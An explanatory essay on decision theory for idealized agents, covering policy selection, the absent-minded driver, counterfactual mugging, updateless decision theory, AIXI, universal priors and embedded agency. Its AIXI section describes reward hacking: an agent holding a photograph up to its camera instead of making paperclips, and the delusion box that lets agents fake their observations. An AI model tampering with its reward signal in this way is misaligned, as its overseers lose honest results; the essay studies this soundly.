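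The proof uses a relation *P* ≫ *Q*, read as "*P* is much better than *Q*". It holds if there is some ε > 0 such that *P*′ ≻ *Q*′ for all lotteries *P*′ and *Q*′ whose probabilities are within ε of those of *P* and *Q* respectively. In other words, the first lottery is still preferred to the second after any small enough change to both.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes: a patient lives, the patient dies, or there is endless torture. The agent always prefers the lottery with the lower probability of torture, and considers the patient only if those probabilities are equal. A 1% chance of torture is much better than a 2% chance, because changing each by a tenth of a percentage point doesn't change which the agent prefers. The patient certainly living is better than the patient certainly dying, but not *much* better, because adding any risk of torture to the first reverses the preference.

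The appendix assigns utilities in nearly the same way as the ordinary proof. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability of the best outcome at which a mixture of best and worst switches from worse than that outcome to better. Here, every mixture of "patient lives" with any chance of torture is worse than "patient dies", so the switch happens at 1. Both outcomes without torture therefore have a utility of 1, and the expected utility of a lottery is the probability that there is no torture.

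Fallenstein proves that this works for any ranking that satisfies Independence, given finitely many outcomes. *P* ≫ *Q* holds exactly when *P* has the higher expected utility, and ≫ satisfies both Independence and Continuity. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, at least two outcomes have different utilities. The agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, but the utility function covers only the agent's most important concern, so it doesn't determine how the agent chooses between options with equal expected utility.

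Fallenstein then argues that ties should be rare. With *n* outcomes, *n* − 1 probabilities determine a lottery, because all *n* must add up to 1. The lotteries therefore form a shape with *n* − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three outcomes and a tetrahedron for four. Fixing the expected utility adds one equation, which removes at least one dimension. In the example, the lotteries with a 1% chance of torture form a line across the triangle. Two lotteries tie only if they lie on exactly the same such line, which Fallenstein calls "an infinitely small target". A perfect Bayesian choosing among finitely many options would seem very unlikely to face a tie.

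People do get ties, because they give up and call two probabilities equal. Fallenstein thinks they should then spend any remaining effort on a better estimate of the risk of torture, since even a tiny chance of reducing it outranks any finite number of lives. An agent might therefore as well give the genie the utility function and leave out the lesser concerns.

This is doubtful when the options are lookup tables. The argument from dimensions works best for lotteries scattered at random through the triangle, but different tables can share many entries. Suppose the commuter cares most about not drowning, and an underpass on the walk floods only after three wet mornings. Of the fourteen rows in the table, only "R, R, R" affects the risk, so the 8,192 tables that prescribe the bus in that row tie exactly. One of them is the muddy-path rule, and another has the commuter walk every other time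 it rains. Two tables picked at random have about an even chance of tying.

A perfect Bayesian might answer that no row is entirely irrelevant to the risk of drowning, since buses sometimes fall into rivers. The ties would then disappear, but a difference of one in a trillion in that risk would decide every row, and the commuter's other interests, such as dry feet, would never count. Fallenstein accepts this consequence and takes it as a sign that people who thought it through would not want such preferences.

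If exact ties remain, the advice to keep calculating doesn't help, because it is meant for reasoners with limited time and the genie has already finished its calculations. It would pick one of the 8,192 tables arbitrarily, although the commuter cares which one. An author whose preferences really break Continuity should therefore write a second utility function for the lesser concerns, and tell the genie to use it only among tables that tie on the first.

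## Choosing one table once, or one action at a time

So far the genie has chosen once between complete tables, but most agents decide what to do as they go along. At the end of *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein describes two ways to apply the theory to an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent can apply it afresh at each moment to the actions then available, taking into account its predictions of its own later choices. Or it can compare complete tables once, pick the best and stick to it. Fallenstein asks readers which is right for someone with a perfect Bayesian genie, and whether it makes any difference.

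Fallenstein planned to answer this in the next post, "Dealing with time". The LessWrong posts that link back to the essay include its mathematical appendix but no such sequel, so it may never have appeared. But Fallenstein wrote the essay to prepare for a series on "updateless anthropics", and updateless decision theory exists to deal with cases where the two methods disagree. Fallenstein's answer was presumably that the difference can matter.

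### When the two methods agree

One commenter answered, "There is no distinction between these." The commenter argued that filling in a table requires applying the first method to every possible future, so one may as well apply it only to the events that actually happen.

For many problems this is right. Suppose the commuter again starts with a 30% chance of rain and a forecaster who predicts rain before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. After hearing the forecast in the evening, the commuter can buy a bus ticket, which is required to board and lowers utility by 3 points. In the morning the commuter sees the weather. Riding the crowded bus lowers utility by another point, while walking lowers it by 10 points in the rain and by nothing otherwise.

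The first method works backwards from the morning. A commuter with a ticket will take the bus if it is wet and walk if it is dry. After a forecast of rain, the chance of rain is 63.2%, so the commuter loses an average of 3 + 0.632 = 3.63 points by buying a ticket and 6.32 by not buying one, and therefore buys. After a dry forecast, the chance of rain is 0.06 / 0.62, or 9.7%. The commuter then loses an average of 3.10 points by buying and 0.97 by not buying, and therefore doesn't buy.

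The second method compares tables before the forecast arrives. Only four are worth considering, since the best choice in the morning is obvious.

| After a wet forecast | After a dry forecast | Cost from wet forecasts | Cost from dry forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy | buy | 1.38 | 1.92 | 3.30 |
| buy | don't buy | 1.38 | 0.60 | 1.98 |
| don't buy | buy | 2.40 | 1.92 | 4.32 |
| don't buy | don't buy | 2.40 | 0.60 | 3.00 |

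The first method produced the table with the lowest total. Each total has two parts, and the choice after a wet forecast affects only the first, so the best table must have the choice that gives 1.38 rather than 2.40. A commuter who has just heard the wet forecast compares 3.63 with 6.32. These are the same two numbers divided by 0.38, the probability of a wet forecast, so the same choice still gives the smaller number.

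This reasoning depends on three conditions. First, the commuter must remember the forecast, because otherwise both rows would have to hold the same answer. Second, the commuter must update by Bayes' rule. Someone who still put the chance of rain at 40% after a dry forecast would expect to lose 3.4 points with a ticket and 4 without one, so they would buy a ticket and depart from the best table. Third, nobody may respond to the table itself. If the bus company could read the table and charged people more, whatever the weather, if they would buy after a wet forecast, the wet-forecast row would affect both parts of the total.

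Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe it as well known that if an agent never forgets what it has seen and done, the best plan stays best while the agent carries it out. It then makes no difference whether the problem is solved one action at a time or all at once. They also assume that preferences stay fixed. People's preferences often change, as when someone sets an alarm in the evening and switches it off in the morning, but the genie evaluates the same formula throughout.

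### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example removes the agent's memory. Before leaving a bar, a driver plans the trip home along a highway. Taking the first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), taking the second leads home (worth 4), and passing both leads to a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and the driver knows that on reaching one, they won't be able to remember whether they have already passed another.

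A driver with a good memory would have a table with a row for each exit and get home. The absent-minded driver's table has only one row, because the driver sees the same thing at both exits. "Exit" earns 0 and "continue" earns 1, so the best fixed table earns 1.

The driver can do better by leaving it to chance. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the expected payoff is

0 × (1 − *p*) + 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

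In *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, Yudkowsky finds the maximum by setting the derivative, 4 − 6*p*, to zero. This gives *p* = 2/3 and a payoff of 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25.

The driver has to randomise on the road, because picking one of the two fixed tables at random in the bar would only average their payoffs of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the agent can meet the same situation twice on one journey without knowing it. Fallenstein's tables never need random entries, because no row comes up twice. But a table might need them if it is for an agent with limited memory, or for several identical agents who must follow the same instructions without communicating. A driver who carries a die can treat its result as an observation instead of using random entries.

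Suppose the driver plans to continue at every exit, but reconsiders on reaching one. The plan takes the driver past both exits, so this one seems equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice the value of the plan. Yet the driver has learned nothing new, because they already knew they would reach an exit.

Randomising doesn't remove the problem. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 always meets the first exit and meets the second two-thirds of the time, so the odds that this is the first are 3 to 2. If the driver can now pick a new *p* for the rest of the trip, its expected payoff is

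(3/5)(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. The driver would abandon the plan. The only plan that survives this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9, and it earns about 1.19, less than the 1.33 available to someone who sticks to the plan made in the bar.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry questioned the analysis and denied that there was a paradox. As Yudkowsky explains their account, the driver decides only what to do at this exit and must take the choice at the other exit as given. If the driver continues at the other exit with probability 2/3, the probability that this is the first exit is 3/5. Exiting here is then worth (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which also averages 8/5, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes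 that the danger of abandoning the plan is only apparent.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept this as one way out, and prove that the best plan always passes this weaker test. They saw some appeal in both ways of reasoning at the exit, but thought neither was always valid. In their own examples, however, an inferior plan can also pass the weaker test, because an agent who reviews one decision at a time and holds the others fixed can't make an improvement that requires changing two decisions together.

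Even the probabilities at the exit are open to dispute. If the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit, two-thirds of all the exits met over many trips are first exits. Another method splits each trip's probability evenly between its exits. Half the trips include one exit and half include two, so the chance that this is the first exit is ½ + ¼ = ¾. Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view on which method was right, though they showed that someone who splits trips can lose money. For example, a coin toss might send a forgetful traveller past either one checkpoint or two. At every checkpoint, the traveller thinks the short route is as likely as the long one, and so accepts a bet that wins $1.10 if this is the short route and loses $1 if it isn't. Half the time the traveller wins $1.10, and the other half loses $2 by taking the bet twice.

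Someone who chooses the table in the bar avoids this dispute, because 4*p* − 3*p*² doesn't include the probability of being at either exit. The commenter who saw no distinction between the methods thought that 2/3 was the obvious answer and that the driver can't use the chance of being at the first exit as an ordinary probability. That may be right, since the chance depends on the policy the driver is choosing. But in saying so, the commenter concedes that the driver should evaluate the whole policy.

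### Counterfactual mugging

In the next case, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, the agent remembers everything, but someone else responds to its policy. Omega, the powerful being from the postal bet, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this, and the coin has come up tails.

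Before the toss, a table with "pay" in the tails row is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a table with "refuse" is worth nothing. After tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. An agent that chooses a table before the toss therefore pays, while an agent that decides afresh refuses. In the commuter's problem, each row affected only its own part of the total. Here the tails row also determines what happens on heads.

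The case can also be made with ordinary people. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* discusses a person who threatens to hunt down and beat up a thief. Suppose a victim loses 100 points from a theft and another 300 from taking revenge. If thieves rob 60% of people who let thefts go but only 5% of people who take revenge, a policy of letting thefts go loses 60 points on average and a policy of revenge loses 20. Once a theft has happened, though, the victim loses 300 more points by taking revenge and gains nothing.

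An agent that decides step by step could get the same benefit by binding itself in advance. Nesov's example is a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega, which makes paying the cheaper option after tails. Whether the agent would sign depends on how it counts the effects of its choices, and one commenter under Fallenstein's post complained that "apply decision theory" doesn't specify how to count them. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, so an agent that follows it will sign before Omega examines it to make the prediction, but not afterwards, even if nobody has seen the coin yet. Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence about the world, including Omega's prediction, so an agent that follows it will usually sign at any time until it sees the coin.

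### Two copies that must give different answers

Wei Dai designed updateless decision theory, or UDT, to choose as if the agent had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives an exact statement of the first version, UDT1. On receiving an input *X*, the agent scores each possible output *Y* by

*EU*(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

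where the sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world, and *M* is the probability of *E* if the agent's program were to return *Y* on input *X*. The agent doesn't use *X* as evidence to rule out histories. The input only identifies which of its possible decisions it is making. In the mugging, *X* is "tails", and the histories in which the coin lands heads still count, so paying scores $4,950 and the agent pays.

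UDT1 still chooses one action at a time, and Dai found a game in which this fails. Someone copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and must answer A or B without communicating. Each wins a prize, say $10, only if their answers differ.

Copy 1 considers what each answer would win. If it assumes that copy 2 will give the same answer, A and B are each worth nothing. If it thinks copy 2 is equally likely to give either answer, each is worth $5. Either way, copy 1 has to break a tie, and so does copy 2. Since they run the same program, they may well break it in the same way, for example by taking the first answer in the alphabet. Both then answer A and win nothing.

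Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, scores complete mappings from inputs to outputs. It first finds the mapping *f* with the highest value of Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*), without using its input, and then looks up the output that *f* gives for that input.

| Copy 1 answers | Copy 2 answers | Prize for each |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

In Fallenstein's second method, two mappings tie for best, but the copies now benefit from breaking ties in the same way. If both choose the second row, copy 1 answers A, copy 2 answers B, and they win. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers its chosen mapping never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

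UDT1 can also fail when the copies need to agree. In LessWrong's example, an agent sees a coin and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless a simulation of it that saw the other side of the coin makes the same choice. If the agent expects the simulation to choose $10 with probability 90%, whatever the agent does, choosing $10 is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9 and choosing $20 is worth 0.1 × $20 = $2, so UDT1 would take the $10. UDT1.1 compares "always $10" with "always $20" and takes the $20.

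More recent work on policy selection has focused on the difficulty of finding the best table. One problem is the huge number of tables. Another is that if the world can respond to an agent's whole policy, then for any table there is a possible world that rewards that table and punishes every other, much like Shah's formula except that the world assigns the points. No agent could learn to do well in all such worlds, so researchers have looked for narrower classes of world in which choosing each action separately is good enough.

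It helps if changing one row has the same effect whatever the other rows contain. This is true in counterfactual mugging, where switching from refusing to paying always adds $4,950. It isn't true in the game with two copies, where switching copy 1 from A to B gains or loses $10 depending on what copy 2 does. UDT also needs a theory of logical uncertainty, which would give an agent probabilities for facts it could in principle work out, such as what its own program will do. According to LessWrong, nobody has yet properly formalised this area.

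### Which information the choice should use

Fallenstein asks for a formula that chooses the best table "given the available information", and has the genie calculate the probabilities from its "Bayesian posterior". Under this formula, choosing a whole table is not enough to make an agent pay in the mugging. If the author calls on the genie before the toss, its posterior gives heads a 50% chance and it picks a table in which the agent pays. If the author calls on it after tails, it scores every table given that the coin landed tails, and the tables in which the agent refuses score $100 higher.

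Whether the agent chooses an act or a table is a separate question from which probabilities it uses. Once the coin has landed tails, the four combinations give these results.

| | Probabilities held now | Probabilities held before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one act | refuse | pay (UDT1) |
| Choose a whole table | refuse | pay (UDT1.1) |

Read literally, Fallenstein's instruction belongs in the bottom left. An agent that chooses a table using today's posterior ignores only later updates. The table can still specify different actions for different observations tomorrow. The agent will keep bargains over coins that nobody has seen yet, but not over coins whose results are already known. Fallenstein seems to have wanted more than this for Clippy and Staples, whose bargain used the probabilities they held before the coin toss.

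An author who prefers an earlier prior has to decide how early, and going further back can favour refusing to pay. Suppose that before meeting anyone, the agent thinks it equally likely to meet Omega or a rival. The rival also tosses a coin, and on heads it pays $10,000 to agents who would refuse Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth ½ × $4,950 = $2,475, and refusing is worth ½ × $5,000 = $2,500. The agent should therefore refuse, even though it would have agreed to pay if it had chosen after meeting Omega but before the toss.

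### Sticking to a plan that now looks worse

Many people think it is irrational to follow a plan after learning that it will do no good. In the discussion *Does this particular thought experiment really have any practical application?*, one reader accepted that a programmer who writes an AI's code before the toss should make the AI pay. But the reader argued that someone who first faces the decision after tails only loses $100 by paying, because a gain is no longer possible. According to LessWrong, Nesov himself pointed out that the community's motto "Rationalists Should Win" could be a reason to refuse.

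The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar complaint about functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. In his example, a demon who predicts choices has put a million dollars in one of two boxes, and the agent can see the money. The theory still evaluates each choice by what the demon would have put there if the theory had recommended that choice, so it treats the visible million as irrelevant. Schwarz also points out that this requires working out what would follow from a logical impossibility, namely that the theory recommends something it doesn't. UDT's function *M* has to do much the same thing.

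McClennen answered the general objection by defending agents who carry out their plans, which he called resolute choice. Someone who can't stick to a plan has to predict their own future departures and settle for a plan they will follow, which may be worse from the start. The absent-minded driver who reconsiders at each exit gets 1.19 instead of 1.33 for this reason. Updateless theorists go further and deny that a resolute agent is acting against its interests. On their view, an agent learns from an observation which row of the table it has reached, but the other rows still count.

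A symmetrical version of the mugging makes their case look stronger. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, and an agent that always refuses gets nothing, so one can't argue here that refusing wins once the coin is known. But this doesn't settle the original case, in which the agent that pays on tails loses $100 and gets nothing in return.

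The argument for keeping to the plan is strongest for the driver, who learns nothing new at the exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior" in that case. The agent in the mugging has learned something that matters, so whether to pay depends on whether it should still care about the branch that didn't happen, and neither side has a proof that would convince the other. The author of a genie's formula mostly avoids this choice. For any coin not yet tossed, the author is in the same position as the programmer, and even the objector would advise the programmer to make the AI pay. The dispute remains only for coins that landed before the author began writing.

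## How a formula gets from a table to the world

Utilities are assigned to outcomes, but a lookup table contains only observations and actions. The commuter's table pairs a rainy morning with taking the bus, but no row records whether the commuter arrives dry. To score a table, the genie needs hypotheses about the world, a weight for each, and a rule for working out what would happen if the agent used the table.

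### The score of a table

The score of a table *p* is

score(*p*) = Σ *w*(*q*) × *U*(*q*, *p*).

The sum covers every hypothesis *q* about the world. The weight *w*(*q*) is the probability the genie assigns to *q*, and *U*(*q*, *p*) is the utility of everything that happens if *q* is true and the agent follows *p*.

We can treat each hypothesis as a computer program that takes in actions and returns observations. The genie runs the program with the table, passing each one's output to the other. Suppose a program makes the first morning dry, the second wet and the third dry. It returns "dry", the matching row of the muddy-path table gives "walk", the program returns "rain", and so on, until the commuter has walked once and taken the bus twice. The program also determines things that the commuter never observes, such as how many other people get wet. The complete run is a world-history, so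 the genie can apply Fallenstein's function *f* to extract the outcome and then find its utility. Rows that the agent never reaches under *q* make no difference to *U*(*q*, *p*), though they may matter under another hypothesis. If the world involves chance, there can be a separate program for each way the chance events might turn out.

The Solomonoff prior gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A program of 20 bits gets eight times the weight of one of 23 bits. The weights add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of a longer one. As observations come in, the genie drops every program that would have returned something else. Dividing the remaining weights by their total would give a true posterior, but it wouldn't change which table is best, because every table's score would be divided by the same number.

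### The camera and the photograph

The best-known formula of this kind belongs to AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI uses the programs and weights just described, but takes all value from its input. Every observation comes with a reward, and AIXI wants the largest total. If it will live for *m* steps and has reached step *k*, it looks for the table *p* that maximises

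Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × (*rₖ* + *rₖ*₊₁ + … + *rₘ*)

and takes the action which that table prescribes. The sum covers the programs that fit everything the agent has done and seen so far, and the *r*s are the rewards that *q* would send if the agent followed *p* from now on. Hutter's own version alternates between picking the best action and averaging over the next observation, which leads to the same choice.

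Suppose someone gives AIXI a camera and sets the reward to the number of paperclips the camera shows. There are two tables to choose from. With table A, the agent makes paperclips, and with table B, it holds up a photograph of paperclips.

| | Paperclips made | Paperclips on camera |
|---|---|---|
| Table A | 10 | 10 |
| Table B | 0 | 1,000 |

AIXI chooses B, and it can do so without being mistaken about anything. A program that correctly predicts the camera's images may well represent a photograph and no paperclips, but the formula never uses that part of the program.

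One suggestion on LessWrong was to let the utility function take the whole sequence of actions and observations, so that its author could deduct points for holding photographs up to the camera. This helps only if the author anticipates every such trick, because the genie would look for a table that gets the same image in a way the deductions don't cover, perhaps by leaving the photograph where the wind will blow it in front of the lens.

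In December 2012, the month in which Fallenstein's appendix appeared, Alex Mennen proposed a more thorough change. Everything that happens depends on the program the world is running and on the agent's actions, so these are what the utility function should take. AIXI's formula already contains the programs, though only as a way to calculate probabilities. Mennen moved the rewards inside the sum over programs and replaced them with a utility:

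Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *U*(*q*, *a*₁*a*₂…*aₘ*),

where the *a*s are the actions that the agent performs if it follows *p* in *q*. *U* can now run the program and count the paperclips in it, assuming that its author has managed to define them. Table A scores 10, table B scores 0, and the genie chooses A.

Mennen thought that this removed any danger of the agent deceiving itself. That seems right when the genie knows that a photograph is only a photograph, but the answer still depends on the weights. Suppose the genie gives 2% to programs in which holding up the picture creates a thousand real paperclips. Table B then scores 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 and beats table A. The genie would still value real paperclips, but it would be wrong about how to make them and would make none. The camera could never reveal the error because it would show the same image whether or not the paperclips existed.

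Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had studied the general problem in 2011 with an imaginary device they called a delusion box, which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. They argued that an agent will use the box if it wants to get reward, reach a particular goal, or predict its observations correctly. They expected only an agent that wants knowledge to leave the box alone, because observations it made up would teach it nothing.

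Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, offered a remedy close to Mennen's. The agent learns a model of its environment, and its utility function applies to that model instead of the raw observations. The function must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, because the agent learns the model from both. Hibbard acknowledged that writing such a function requires some prior assumptions about the environment, since the function must refer to things in a model the agent hasn't learned yet.

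Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), defends the approach by comparing it with how people think. A person watching a film updates a model of a make-believe world without changing their model of the real one, and the two models affect what the person wants in very different ways. Someone might try a delusion box to find out how it works without wanting to live in it. In the book's version, utility depends on the internal states of a single program that the agent infers from its history. Mennen's formula averages over all the programs that fit, which is safer when two of them are almost equally likely, because an agent that uses only the likelier one would ignore, for example, a 40% chance that it is looking at a photograph.

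### Whether there is a best table

The genie can pick the table with the highest score only if there is one. Fallenstein's limit on the number of options guarantees that there is. But an agent that might go on forever has infinitely many tables, even if its possible actions and observations are finite in number, and the scores may approach a value that no table reaches.

Mennen's example has two actions, *a* and *b*. If the agent first chooses *b* at step *n*, its utility is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. If it chooses *a* for ever, its utility is 0. At every step, the agent can do better by waiting one more step before choosing *b*. An agent that always takes the more promising next action therefore never chooses *b*, and its utility is 0. A paperclip maximiser could put off making paperclips for ever in the same way if it never ran out of room and its factories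 doubled in number in every year that it made none.

The trouble comes from a jump in utility. The plans "wait until step 10", "wait until step 100" and "wait until step 1,000" agree with "wait for ever" over longer and longer stretches, and their utilities approach 1, yet waiting for ever has utility 0. Mennen ruled out such jumps with a continuity condition. If a series of action sequences approaches a limiting sequence, meaning that the action at each step eventually settles on the limiting sequence's action, then their utilities must approach the limiting sequence's utility. This condition is unrelated to the Continuity axiom, which concerns small probabilities.

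If the continuity condition holds and utilities can't grow without limit, a best table exists. Some sequence of tables has scores that approach the highest possible value. Because there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these tables have the same action in the first row. Among those, infinitely many also have the same action in the second row, and so on. These shared actions make up a new table, and by the continuity condition its score equals that highest value.

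Discounting is one way to meet the condition. If Mennen's agent multiplies its utility by 0.9 for every step that passes, choosing *b* is worth 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so it should choose *b* at step 4. For authors who dislike the condition, Mennen suggested choosing a table whose utility is within some tiny amount of the limit and sticking to it. An agent willing to lose less than 0.01 could choose *b* at step 101.

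*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the same waiting example as a warning, then proves that a version of AIXI has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function. Its utility functions take histories of actions and observations instead of programs, but this need not bring the photograph back. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, one can define the utility of a history as the average of Mennen's *U* over all the programs that could have produced it, using their posterior weights. This ranks the tables exactly as Mennen's formula does, but it builds the agent's prior into its utility function.

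A reader of *Why you must maximize expected utility* proposed a gambling game as a counterexample to the whole theory. A player bets $1 that a die will not come up 1. A win doubles the money, and the player must then either bet all of it again or leave for good. The chance of winning *n* times in a row is (5/6)*ⁿ*, and the player then has 2*ⁿ* dollars, so a plan to stop after *n* wins is worth (5/3)*ⁿ* dollars on average. That is $1.67 for one win, $2.78 for two and about $165 for ten. Each extra bet looks worthwhile, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

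Another commenter answered that the player should compare complete strategies instead of adding up single bets. Never stopping is the worst strategy, so the theory doesn't recommend it. The theory doesn't recommend any other strategy either, because every plan to stop is worse than a plan to stop one win later. The commenter called the values an arithmetic progression. They form a geometric one, since each is 5/3 times the last, but the argument works either way.

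The game also depends on utility being proportional to money. A third commenter calculated that someone with $1 million whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would stop after 25 wins, with about $33.6 million in winnings. Mennen's limit on utilities and Fallenstein's limit on options both exclude the original game, but a finite game can still have an unwelcome answer. If the player may bet at most 100 times and cares only about expected dollars, the best plan is to bet all 100 times, which leaves about one chance in 83 million of winning anything.

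### Programs that stop

If the hypotheses include every program, some will eventually stop returning observations. A genie might give 50% to programs that make tomorrow dry, 30% to programs that make it wet, and 20% to programs that stop returning observations before tomorrow. No algorithm can filter out all the programs that stop, so the author has to decide what the missing 20% means.

The usual interpretation is that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter knew of no strong argument for this and thought it just as natural to see the missing weight as ignorance, since a program that stops may just not predict what comes next. On that view, the 20% could belong to dry weather, wet weather or any mixture of the two, and the agent needs a rule for choosing without a definite probability. They studied a pessimistic rule, which assumes for each table that the missing weight falls where it does the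 most harm.

The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can play safe for a reward of 1 at every step, or take a risk for a reward of 2 with an even chance that everything stops before that reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking the risk is worth only 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, even a pessimist can count on a reward of at least 1 at every step from then on, because 1 is the smallest reward possible in the environment. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent should prefer it.

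If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a string of zeros and the interpretations agree. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and suggest that someone might instead find a principled way to share out the missing weight. The most common proposal is to ignore the programs that have stopped and scale up the weights of the others. A genie with unlimited computing power could presumably tell which programs stop, but its formula would still need a utility for histories that break off.

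### When the prior decides the answer

Since 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) depends on the length of a program, it depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for prediction. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence. For a time, AIXI seemed similarly robust. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter admitted that he could not prove useful bounds on how well the agent would do, or even say what to try to prove, but he firmly believed that it was universally optimal.

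Hutter later helped to undermine this belief in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which constructs languages that give some weight to every hypothesis but make AIXI behave absurdly. In the first, designed for an agent with a fixed lifetime, every program begins with a string of bits, one for each step of the agent's life. A 1 swaps the agent's two possible actions at that step. So for each world in which taking the bus keeps the commuter dry, there is an equally likely world in which walking does. All policies tie, so what the agent does depends only on how it breaks ties.

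Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any policy, such as "always take the bus". Rewards lie between 0 and 1. About half the total weight goes to a hypothesis that behaves like an ordinary mixture of worlds while the agent obeys the policy, but gives it a reward of 0 for ever once it disobeys. The ordinary mixture itself gets a weight of ε/2. With ε = 0.01, an obedient agent remains 99% sure that disobeying would bring a reward of 0 for ever, so disobeying is worth less than 0.01. It will therefore obey unless it expects 0.01 or less from obeying.

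Experience can't correct this belief, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations until the agent disobeys. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that predicts only a third of the bits correctly, even though random guessing would get half right. They also show that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some prior makes that policy almost as good as the best. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of language.

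A sensible author might avoid these languages as unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are, but nobody has satisfactorily defined "natural". A 2010 attempt to find a stable average over all languages, based on how easily each can simulate the others, ended in a proof that none exists. Another idea is to accept only languages with short translators to and from a reference language, but someone then has to choose the reference language, and a language with short translators can still give a bad prior. With ε = 0.01, programs from the reference language need only seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic one.

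Others would make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the language. But it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It also meets this standard if it falls into an inescapable trap, because even the best possible performance inside the trap is very poor. Bayesian agents without added exploration do better in some narrower settings, such as when the agent can recover from any mistake and looks far enough ahead. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but not those of policies it never tries.

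None of this helps much with a single choice between complete tables. A table can include exploration, but the genie will choose such a table only if its prior already makes exploring look worthwhile. Fallenstein's instruction to choose "given the available information" therefore leaves the prior unspecified. Two genies with the same evidence and the same *U* can choose different tables if their priors are based on different languages.

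### A genie inside its world

*U*(*q*, *p*) also assumes that the program *q* has a place where the table's actions go in and a place where observations come out. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant question this in *Embedded Agency* (2019) by contrasting Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is playing real life. Alexei sees the game only on a screen and affects it only with a controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself because he isn't in any of them. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve and smaller than it, so she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She is also made of the same kind of material as everything else, so other things can damage or copy her.

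AIXI is like Alexei. It considers only worlds that a computer could run, but no computer could run AIXI, so it never has an accurate hypothesis about a world that contains AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. A complete program for Emmy's world already determines what she will do, and it has no place to insert a different table. If the program contains two copies of her, it is also unclear whether changing "her" action means changing what one copy does or what both do.

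In the central example, Emmy chooses between $5 and $10. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero, and calculating her expected utility given that she takes the $5 requires dividing by zero.

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse and take the $5. Suppose it takes the $10 by default but first looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it found a proof that "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing," it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, then the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent will find the proof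 and take the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent's uncertainty about its own action makes the calculation possible but doesn't make it sensible. This answers the common reply that a real agent can never be certain what it will do. A robot might almost always go left, and go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then correctly expect that if it goes right, it will be malfunctioning and other things will go wrong as well. If it goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

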